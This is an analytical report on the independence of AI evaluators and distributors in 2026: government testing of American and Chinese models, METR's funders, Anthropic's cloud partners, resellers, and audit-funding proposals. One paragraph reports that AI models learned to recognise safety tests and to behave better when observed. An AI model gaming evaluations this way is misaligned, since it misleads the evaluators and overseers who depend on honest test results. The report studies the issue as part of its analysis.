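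CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could neither refuse access nor watch the tests. CAISI needed the developers' cooperation to test the hacking ability of closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off. In this respect, the agency was more independent of the Chinese company than of the American ones.

CAISI and the UK institute had less evidence on Kimi K3, which they tested before its weights were due to be released. According to CAISI, the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 never gained full control of a target in those tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Around the same time, Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world for general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates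 risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The two results are compatible, since a model can be good at most things and mediocre at hacking, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a misleading picture.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish these security assessments even faster, within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the proposal, has an editors' note that treats the threats the proposal describes as arguments for holding China back. Hasty findings would make that suspicion easier to believe, and three days is much less than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard recommends for an independent evaluation.

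Safety comparisons can also mislead if some models are better than others at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. If American models were better at this in 2025, some of their safety advantage may have come from behaving better when they recognised a test. That would favour American models even if the evaluator were unbiased.

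### Which results the public sees

The US government has a stake in these results. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the House Homeland Security Committee wants the country to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and that the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in autumn 2026.

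In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Senator Ted Budd asked them to reconsider, arguing that CAISI's public reports help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026). In July CAISI published its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The government reviews new American models under a confidential framework, and neither the companies nor the government has to release the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

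This selective publication may matter more than any bias within a test. Even if every CAISI report were accurate, foreign readers would learn in detail about the weaknesses of Chinese models and much less about those of American ones. The reports include American models for comparison but do not fully assess them.

The agency's position has since weakened. By November, it had a new name and no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

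### Britain tests American models by permission

The UK institute is richer, but it has no legal power to make an American company hand over a model. Developers cooperate voluntarily and decide which versions to share, and Anthropic reportedly did not share Mythos 5.1. Developers that cooperate get skilled testing at British taxpayers' expense and can tell customers that a government has examined their models.

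The UK's AI Safety Institute describes itself as a check on developers, not a regulator. It does not declare models safe, and it keeps commercially sensitive and security-related findings private. In May 2024, it published results for five leading models but identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so a hospital, for example, could not tell which to avoid. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and named both models in their published reports.

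Some of the companies the institute tests also support its work. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme for research on keeping AI under control, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI's share is equivalent to about a fifth of the £27 million awarded in the programme's first round. The money goes to outside researchers, so no tester would lose a salary over an honest report on OpenAI. But the institute could lose a partner that ministers were proud to announce (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

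### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese evaluators have also tested American models. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested leading Chinese and American models together for dangers such as help with biological weapons and self-replication. They concluded that no model had crossed their red lines. They relied on versions that the developers had already released, and they did not frame the results as a contest between countries.

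Chinese authorities were building their own safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It could eventually become a counterpart to CAISI's tests and raise the same question about whose models it favours. Chinese testers would have more trouble getting access than Americans, who can often download the Chinese models they want to test. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, let alone versions with the safeguards switched off.

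### Whom does METR serve?

Private evaluators can work for several governments at once. METR has a small contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it lists the UK institute as both a partner and a donor. Each of these relationships could influence METR differently.

| Party | What METR gets from it | What it could withdraw | How METR might be tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
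| Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Early access, internal information and free tokens | All of these | To soften its findings |
| European AI Office | A fee and a say in how the EU assesses risk | The contract | To emphasise risks that the office oversees |
| UK AI Security Institute | Donations and joint work | Both | To avoid criticising the institute's methods |
| US government | Membership of its testing consortium | Foreign staff's access to models, through an order like the one in June 2026 | To avoid conflict over security |
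| Private donors | Most of its income | Future donations | To keep attention on the dangers they care about |

METR is American but also receives European and British money, which partly offsets national loyalties. No single government could bankrupt it, and it has less reason than CAISI to flatter American companies. The European contract may also counter some of the pressure from developers, because a regulator has little use for an adviser that understates risks.

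Brussels cannot replace the access that OpenAI and Anthropic give METR, so advising the European AI Office does not make METR less dependent on them. It may make METR more dependent, since the office values METR's advice partly because METR has seen inside the companies the office supervises. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR would also become less useful to the office. Losing the European contract would cost METR a small part of its income but would not affect its access to OpenAI.

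METR's funders also share an interest in the danger it studies. If METR concluded that losing control of AI was very unlikely, its donors, the European AI Office, and the UK institute would all have less reason to support it, so these conflicts of interest add up. METR has strong reasons to protect its credibility, and its technical work may be entirely sound, but having many funders doesn't offset a bias they share.

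Confidentiality creates another conflict, because METR may learn something from its work inside a developer that would help the European AI Office but be unable to share it. METR also restricts what its own staff can know, and its strictest level keeps information in silos. This protects developers' secrets, but the European AI Office may be paying for advice from people who can't use everything METR knows. SecureBio is in a similar position, since it also advises governments while reviewing a developer's work.

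### Do government testers agree with each other?

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. They included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In the first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore all examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, skill in several languages and made-up answers. Later rounds covered safety in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents.

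In these exercises, testers using the same model could get different results because of small differences in method. Human and AI graders also sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. The network has since published a list of good practices and open questions about measurement, according to NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how much test setup can affect scores. Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics problems, and CAISI used it. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower, while the leading models in the comparison were usually within a few points of each other. A tester who left it out would have unintentionally made GLM-5.2 look clearly the worst. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, tools and limits on how much text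 a model may process.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives a single set of results from both institutes, so readers cannot tell how closely the two would have agreed if each had worked alone. Knowing that would be more useful to a third country deciding whether to trust either of them.

Governments could also save money by accepting each other's tests. Under an earlier agreement with the American institute, Scale AI offered to test a developer's model once, and the developer could choose to share the results with the whole network. A mistake by Scale could then mislead every government that relied on the results, as can happen when two governments hire the same evaluator. Meta, which develops its own AI models, later bought a large stake in Scale.

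### Could rivals trust a neutral evaluator?

A neutral country would have no leading AI company to protect and no reason to prefer American or Chinese models. An international body could go further by employing people from both sides, who would notice if a test favoured one side. The International AI Safety Report, a research review with contributions from experts in many countries, is a modest precedent. The UK government (2025) awarded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, a £720,000 contract to deliver one edition. But a British-funded report run from Canada is only partly neutral, and its writers worked from published research, so no company had to open its systems.

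Testing requires more trust than reviewing, because the evaluator has to see things that developers and governments want to hide. American security agencies are moving toward more secrecy. Under the executive order of June 2026, they are to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The agencies are unlikely to give those tests to a body with Chinese staff, and China would presumably be reluctant to share its own.

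Neutral countries also depend on the rivals. If Switzerland hosted an evaluator that offended Washington, the US government could order American developers to cut off foreign access, as it did in June. The host would also need skilled testers and a lot of computing power, and most neutral countries have less of both than Britain.

Nuclear inspectors have had some success with a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects samples from nuclear sites and can send parts of the same sample to laboratories in different countries, so it doesn't have to trust any single laboratory. Its agreements with governments oblige them to let inspectors in. Nobody has an equivalent right to inspect AI companies, and a company cannot give several laboratories a copy of a closed model without risking its theft.

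Open-weight models don't have this problem. American and Chinese institutes could both download GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, agree on a set of tests and settings, and publish their results on the same day. A neutral body could write the hidden questions, so neither side could train on them or suspect the other of choosing them. If the scores matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's work. If the scores differed, outsiders could rerun the tests on the same files to look for the cause.

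## What is known about the fees, information and rival products of AI distributors

Distributors reveal much less about their conflicts of interest than METR or Apollo does. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft before it could sell shares to the public. The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus it filed with American regulators on 26 October. Its figures are fairly reliable because investors can sue over false ones, although auditors had not yet checked the 2026 figures. Its risk warnings are weaker evidence, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned.

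### The fee for selling Claude

A business can buy Anthropic's Claude models through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). For 2025, Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion, or 47 per cent of revenue, and the fees at roughly $351 million. The two companies therefore kept about 16 per cent of those sales.

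The rate for 2026 is harder to work out because the $3.2 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year includes advertising. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, reports that fees to channel partners, the companies that help to sell Claude, rose by $2.7 billion compared with the first half of 2025. Sales, marketing and partnerships together had cost only $120 million in that earlier period, so the fees in 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. Sales through the three cloud companies were about $7.8 billion, so if all the fees went to them, they kept 35 or 36 per cent.

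That is an upper limit, because channel partners also include consulting firms. But the rate has probably risen well above 16 per cent, because at that rate other partners would have received more than $1.4 billion in six months, while Anthropic's main programme for them had an initial budget of $100 million for the year.

Amazon's cut of Anthropic's sales through its platform may have risen as a percentage of sales without anyone renegotiating the contract. Amazon has received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on those sales, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Gross profit here is what remains of the customer's payment after the cost of running the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had 12 cents of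 each dollar left after serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. Half of that would be 6 per cent of sales in 2025 and about 43 per cent in 2026.

Google usually takes 20 to 30 per cent of what remains after infrastructure costs when it resells partners' software, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Anthropic планирует увеличить к 2029 году расходы на облака до $80 млрд*. If 85 cents of each dollar of sales remains after those costs, that would be 17 to 26 per cent of sales in 2026, and a mixture of Amazon's and Google's terms would come out near the upper limit. A fee taken from profit would also fit 2024, when Anthropic paid the cloud companies only about $1.3 million, presumably because there was so little profit to share. This is still a guess, because the 85 cents is an average for the whole company and the contracts under which the cloud companies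 sell Claude are not among the 33 exhibits described by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the theory that a successful supplier outgrows its distributors. Anthropic could hire a very large sales force for $2.7 billion in half a year, yet the cloud companies' share of its revenue has quadrupled since 2023. One likely reason is that the cloud companies also host the model and already have contracts with the customers, whose security departments approved them years ago. But their share barely grew between 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though Microsoft had joined Amazon and Google as a seller, so direct sales may be catching up.

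### Investor, supplier, seller and rival

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They are also its main suppliers of computing power.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | About 9% | At least 6.6% | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on computing | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |
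| Sells Claude through | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
| Rival models it sells | Nova | Gemini | OpenAI's models and its own MAI models |

The shareholdings give the cloud companies little formal power, which comes instead from their other roles. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic must pay the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing power, and can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the commitment to Google grew by almost $7 billion in the week between the first and second versions of the filing.

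The roles also affect one another. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in old, interest-free loans. When they fall due, Amazon may keep money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements instead of taking cash. Google has promised up to $20 billion in further financing, but it can defer some of that money if Anthropic's revenue misses certain targets, and Google's own sales staff affect that revenue. Anthropic has exceeded every target so far, but the targets are blacked out in the published agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one.

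The dependence is partly mutual. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that OpenAI and Anthropic together supplied about 45 per cent of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 25 per cent of Azure's and 6 per cent of Amazon's cloud revenue. A supplier that mistreated such a customer would normally risk losing it, but Anthropic has promised to keep paying Google until 2033, so it can threaten only to buy less than it otherwise would have.

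### What each side can see

Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". According to Reuters, it added that this could influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they try to sell Claude. A cloud company knows how much each of its customers uses Claude and what they pay for it. As a supplier, it also knows what computing Anthropic buys and at what price, so it could estimate how much Claude costs to run. It could then work out roughly how far it could undercut Claude with its own model. Amazon knows less about most of the outside sellers whose products it has copied in its online shop.

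Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers that is unavailable to others.

In return, Anthropic learns who the customers are, because it sets the prices and has its own contracts with them, unlike a manufacturer that loses track of its goods once they reach a wholesaler. It knows less about what they do with Claude, because Amazon has told Bedrock customers that model developers cannot see their prompts. Many customers want that protection, but it means that Amazon, which did not build the model, may be the company best placed to notice misuse of Claude on Bedrock.

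The cloud companies also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and it was relying on third parties, mainly the cloud companies, to collect 60 per cent of that. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow.

### How far a 9 per cent stake offsets steering

A distributor that owns part of its supplier has an incentive to sell the supplier's product. The reported terms allow a rough estimate of how strong Amazon's incentive is.

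Suppose that a customer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock, that it costs $15 to run the model, and that Amazon and Anthropic split the remaining $85 equally. Each gets $42.50. If the customer had spent the $100 on an Amazon model that costs as much to run, Amazon would have kept the whole $85. It therefore gains $42.50 by steering the customer to its own model, which is exactly what Anthropic loses. As the owner of 9 per cent of Anthropic, Amazon bears $3.83 of that loss, so its net gain is $38.67. In general, if *s* is the distributor's stake in the developer,

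*gain from steering = (1 − s) × developer's profit on the sale*

The stake thus reduces the incentive by 9 per cent. Amazon's loans could convert into another 11 per cent of Anthropic, but its agreements cap its stake at 12 per cent unless Amazon waives the limit. Even a 20 per cent stake would leave a gain of $34.

Amazon's Anthropic shares are worth far more than Anthropic's current profits, but by this estimate a fall in their value would offset less than a fifth of what Amazon gains when Anthropic loses sales. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that at the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion counting all potential shares, and Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth over $100 billion. That valuation is about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. If losing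 $100 of yearly sales cut Anthropic's value in proportion, Amazon's stake would fall by about $200. But Amazon would also earn the extra $42.50 every year, which would be worth about $1,060 if investors valued each dollar of its yearly profit at $25.

The price difference between Claude and Amazon's Nova models protects Anthropic more than Amazon's stake in the company does. Amazon has marketed Nova largely as a cheaper alternative, so a customer who switched would probably spend much less than the $100 they had spent on Claude. If the customer spent $50 on Nova and running costs fell in proportion, Amazon would keep $42.50, the same as from Claude. Because Amazon would also bear a share of Anthropic's loss, the customer would have to spend about $54.50 on Nova before Amazon gained by steering the customer there.

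Google has more to gain. If it takes its usual 25 per cent rate for partners' software on the $85 left from a $100 Claude sale, it earns $21.25. Its 6.6 per cent stake in Anthropic is worth another $4.21. Google would come out ahead if the customer spent more than about $30 on Gemini instead. Gemini is also a much closer substitute for Claude than Nova is.

Minimum spending commitments also weaken one of Amazon's reasons to sell Claude. A supplier of computing power normally wants the models that run on its machines to sell well. But Anthropic owes Amazon the committed $110 billion however many customers Claude has, so Amazon loses little as a supplier when one customer switches from Claude. It would lose a lot if Anthropic could not pay its bills, so it has a reason to avoid ruining Anthropic but not to win it every sale.

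### Is there evidence of actual steering?

No published study or court case appears to show a cloud company steering customers from a developer's model to its own. Anthropic told investors only that it could happen. The growth in cloud companies' sales of Claude counts against the crudest kind of steering, which would be hiding Claude from customers. But nobody knows how much more of it these companies would have sold if they had no models of their own.

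Some steering would be very hard for customers to notice. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded available computing power. A cloud company short of chips must decide whether to use its next batch for Claude or its own model. A customer who finds Claude slow and the cloud company's model fast may switch without anyone recommending it.

The most suspicious episode came before the US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. Gizmodo traced the restrictions to a report from Amazon about the model's dangers. At the time, Amazon was reportedly preparing its own AI agent for finding security flaws, which is one of Fable's strengths. According to a headline on The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* page, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted.

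That timing is weak evidence of a bad motive. Amazon lost its fees while the model was unavailable, and the restrictions put the value of its stake at risk. A distributor that finds a danger in a product ought to report it, and Amazon may have been better placed to find one than most evaluators because it had the model on its own servers. Amazon told Gizmodo that the two companies have a partnership "grounded in technical collaboration". But it was unofficially evaluating a product that it sold, partly owned and was about to compete with, so even an honest warning from it is hard to take at face value.

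### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and for years was the only cloud company allowed to sell its models. Under their contract, OpenAI gave Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, and Microsoft gave OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025.

One clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches humans at most valuable work. OpenAI therefore had a reason to say that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any such declaration. This would have been an unusual job for an evaluator, because two parties with opposing interests would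 both have relied on its verdict.

The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, before the panel had to decide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whatever happens to the technology, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. The Information reported that the trigger was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break the contract. OpenAI still pays Microsoft its 20 per cent, up to a total limit and only until 2030. Microsoft pays OpenAI nothing for sales on Azure.

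This has changed which customers Microsoft might steer, and towards which models. Suppose again that a $100 sale costs $15 to serve. Before April, Microsoft kept $65 when it sold an OpenAI model on Azure and would have kept $85 on a model of its own. Now it keeps $85 on both, so it no longer has a reason to favour its own models on any particular sale. But it has a stronger reason to recommend OpenAI's models over Claude, on which it earns only a fee.

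Microsoft also has a reason to compete with OpenAI for the same customer. If the customer buys the model directly from OpenAI, Microsoft gets $20 from the revenue share and, if its stake is still about a quarter, about $16 more as a shareholder. That is less than half of what it earns by making the sale itself. OpenAI gets nothing from a sale on Azure, so it would rather sell directly or through a cloud company that pays it.

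Microsoft has also become a developer. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, a language model it trained itself, and the October agreement freed it to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Its licence lets it keep selling OpenAI's models until 2032 while it tries to build replacements. This fits the economic models of entry, in which a distributor competes with its supplier when it can do so without losing the supplier's product.

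The best evidence against extreme steering also comes from Microsoft. In September 2025 it added Claude to Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, even though Anthropic's models then ran on Amazon's servers and Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI. But Copilot is Microsoft's own product, so Microsoft loses customers if the model inside it is poor. It has less to lose when it sells a model to a company that builds its own product, and that company may blame its own engineers for poor results.

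The two contracts also make the developers' revenues hard to compare. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording $100 of revenue and a $16 marketing cost. Under net accounting it would record $84 of revenue and no cost, and its profit would be the same. American accounting rules allow both methods, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic defends the gross method by saying it is the "principal" in the sale, the accounting term for the party that provides the service and sets its price. OpenAI has complained to investors that the gross method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The choice of method also affects how important the cloud companies appear. If they received all the partner fees in the first half of 2026, their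 share of Anthropic's revenue would be about 37 per cent on a net basis, compared with the published 48 per cent.

### National partners

The cloud companies sell in most countries, but almost two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025 were in the United States. Elsewhere, developers often rely on a large local company that customers already know.

OpenAI's partner in Japan is the technology investor SoftBank. They announced a joint venture in February 2025, and SoftBank said its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. The venture, SB OAI Japan, is half owned by OpenAI and half by SoftBank's side. SoftBank also held about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and one of its subsidiaries builds Japanese-language models called Sarashina. This makes SoftBank an investor, a customer, a seller and potentially a rival, much like the American cloud companies.

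OpenAI has less reason to bypass SoftBank in Japan because the two companies jointly own the venture that sells its products there. If the venture makes a $20 profit on a sale, OpenAI already gets $10, so selling without SoftBank would earn it only another $10, and it would have to find the customers itself. Both owners also learn what Japanese companies want, whereas Samsung SDS, an ordinary reseller, can keep more of what it learns about its customers to itself.

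Both of the venture's owners profit when a customer chooses OpenAI, so a Japanese company that asks it which developer is best should expect it to recommend OpenAI. The venture's name makes that bias obvious. The bias may be harder to see in SoftBank's telephone and IT salespeople, because a customer that has dealt with them for years may think they are more neutral than they are. SoftBank has also promised to buy the products itself, so the venture's early sales are a poor guide to what independent Japanese customers think of them.

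Some national arrangements place several intermediaries between the AI developer and the user. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, which SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run in Germany on Microsoft's Azure technology. Civil servants using it would deal with SAP, which depends on Microsoft, which licenses the models from OpenAI. The arrangement is meant to keep German data under German control, but it also lets each company blame another when something goes wrong.

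### Consultants with a favourite developer

In many countries, a company that wants to use AI first asks a consulting firm for advice. CRN's *Anthropic Takes Step Toward IPO Amid Channel Development* lists Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and Tata Consultancy Services among Anthropic's partners. These firms advise clients worldwide, and most would describe themselves as neutral between developers.

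Anthropic rewards its partners in ways that do not look like a commission. Its partner programme pays for training, certification and joint marketing, and had certified more than 150,000 people at over 4,000 organisations by the end of September 2026, according to Haranas. The American partner Caylent had about 100 Anthropic certifications early in the year and more than 1,300 by October. Its chief executive, Val Henderson, said the firm aimed to be Anthropic's top integrator and that Anthropic was introducing it to more customers.

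A firm in Caylent's position has two reasons to recommend Claude even when a rival model would suit the client slightly better. Its staff know Claude best, and it might receive fewer introductions if it often recommended rival models. Neither is a payment for a particular sale, so a rule requiring advisers to disclose commissions would not cover them. But consultants trained on Claude will also do a better job with it, and a client may reasonably prefer a slightly worse model used by people who understand it. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell expertise from bias, as they did with the Hong Kong traders' markups.

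### The American export programme

Governments have also started to act as distributors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose a package that includes chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell it. If the department approves the package, the companies can get diplomatic help and priority for government loans and guarantees.

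A buyer that gets its chips and model as a package from a group of companies deals with a single seller and may get cheap finance. This could be valuable to a country with few engineers who could put the parts together. But a buyer that mainly wants the chips may end up with a model it would not have chosen, and the companies in the group have little reason to tell it about a better one from outside. Steering a customer to a package is also more profitable than steering it to a model, because the customer cannot easily replace one part later.

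The companies in such a group answer to their shareholders and to the US government. After the June 2026 order, a foreign company could at least switch from Anthropic to another developer on the same servers, but a country that had bought a whole package would depend on the US government for the servers as well.

The Commerce Department also runs CAISI, so a minister in a third country choosing between an American package and a Chinese open-weight model may get a sales offer for the first and a safety assessment of the second from the same department. CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that its testers have some independence from the sales effort. The department could make that independence more credible by having CAISI publish equally detailed reports on the American models in the packages.

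### Resellers without permission

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so some customers there buy access from resellers that open accounts elsewhere and pass requests along. The developers have no contract with these resellers, which are accountable only to their customers, and those customers would find it hard to sue over an unauthorized service.

Developers learn very little about who uses their models through unauthorised resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. It said that commercial resellers had helped them get access, and that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic competes with all three companies and was arguing for tighter controls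 on chip exports, so it had an interest in making the problem sound large. If its account is right, these resellers helped rivals enter the market more directly than any authorised distributor has.

A reseller can see everything that passes through it, including any confidential documents that customers paste into their prompts. It can also change the responses they get. Researchers at CISPA, a German computer-security institute, tested three unofficial services that claimed to offer leading models. In about 46 per cent of their tests of model identity, the model answering did not match the one advertised. They also found 187 academic papers that had relied on unofficial services, so some published findings about leading models may be about cheaper ones.

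This is the clearest evidence that any AI distributor gives customers a worse product for its own profit, though it is closer to fraud than to steering, because the customer never agrees to the substitute. The steering condition predicts it well. The reseller saves the price difference between the two models on every request, has no contract with the developer to lose, and is rarely caught by customers. Customers could detect the worst substitutions by sending the same questions to the official service, but those with access to that service would not need the reseller.

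## Rules and proposals for keeping AI intermediaries independent

A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheap model for an expensive one commits fraud under existing law, but most conflicts of interest among AI evaluators and distributors are legal. The new rules that lawmakers and researchers have written apply mainly to evaluators, and they differ on who selects the evaluator, pays it, guarantees its access and checks its work.

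### Limits on shares and on income from one client

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the whole company behind a model, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the developer. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI in general and want the leading developers to reach the second-lowest soon.

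Developers would still choose their auditors, at least at first, but standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the developer. Other team members could if they disclosed them, because a total ban might leave too few experts.

Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit firm should not depend on any one client for a "material" share of its revenue. Other professions usually set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. The proposal sets no figure for AI because there are fewer than 12 leading developers. A firm whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. A firm that earned $2 million from each of four developers would need about $5.3 million from other work to meet a 15 per cent limit.

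A limit on revenue also does not cover dependence on access. METR charges developers nothing, so it would meet any such limit, but it cannot do most of its work without their cooperation. Apollo Research charges fees and might exceed the limit.

Brundage and colleagues agree that banning fees tied to the verdict is not enough, since an auditor may still expect a good verdict to bring more work. They list other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, regulators, corporate customers and an industry levy, and recommend research instead of choosing one. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, but under Accenture's contract with Anthropic, announced in September, the developer still pays the evaluator directly.

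Insurers are the most interesting candidates to evaluate AI systems independently. An insurer has to pay the claims if it underestimates a risk and loses the customer if it overestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate verdict. But it only cares about losses it covers. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $100 billion one.

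Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit would accredit AI auditors, repeat some of their work and punish bad practice. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single country controlled it.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other evaluators, which would gain if more developers had to buy audits. That is a reason to be careful with its arguments for more auditing. Its case for limits on shares and revenue is more credible, because those limits would cost some of the same organisations money.

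### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires an evaluator to have enough access to ask a model open-ended questions, enough computing power to repeat and vary the tests, and enough time. The evaluator must also control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how the results are presented. Its pay cannot depend on what it finds, and it must disclose possible conflicts of interest.

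The standard lets the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and no authority enforces it. It also doesn't help evaluators if no developer will give them access. It is useful because readers can compare an evaluation with a fixed list of conditions, as they could with SecureBio's hurried test of OpenAI's Astra.

### A common fund and a public broker

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the evaluators. Each would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the biggest companies. The upper figure is five times CAISI's annual budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move evaluators to a new developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Developers that retaliated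 would face sanctions.

The plan stops developers from choosing their own evaluators, which seems to matter more than who pays. But contributions would be voluntary at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would bring the founding members together. If five developers each paid $30 million a year, one that disliked a report could cut the fund's budget by a fifth by withdrawing, so the fund's managers would face a version of the honesty condition too. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

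Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, the forerunner of the TÜV companies. The precedent is awkward because TÜV Rheinland later certified PIP's breast implants for years without discovering the company's fraud. The original association pooled the money of firms that feared explosions in their own buildings, whereas PIP's customers bore the risk while PIP chose the certifier. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a disaster would hurt them too, but most of the harm could fall on others.

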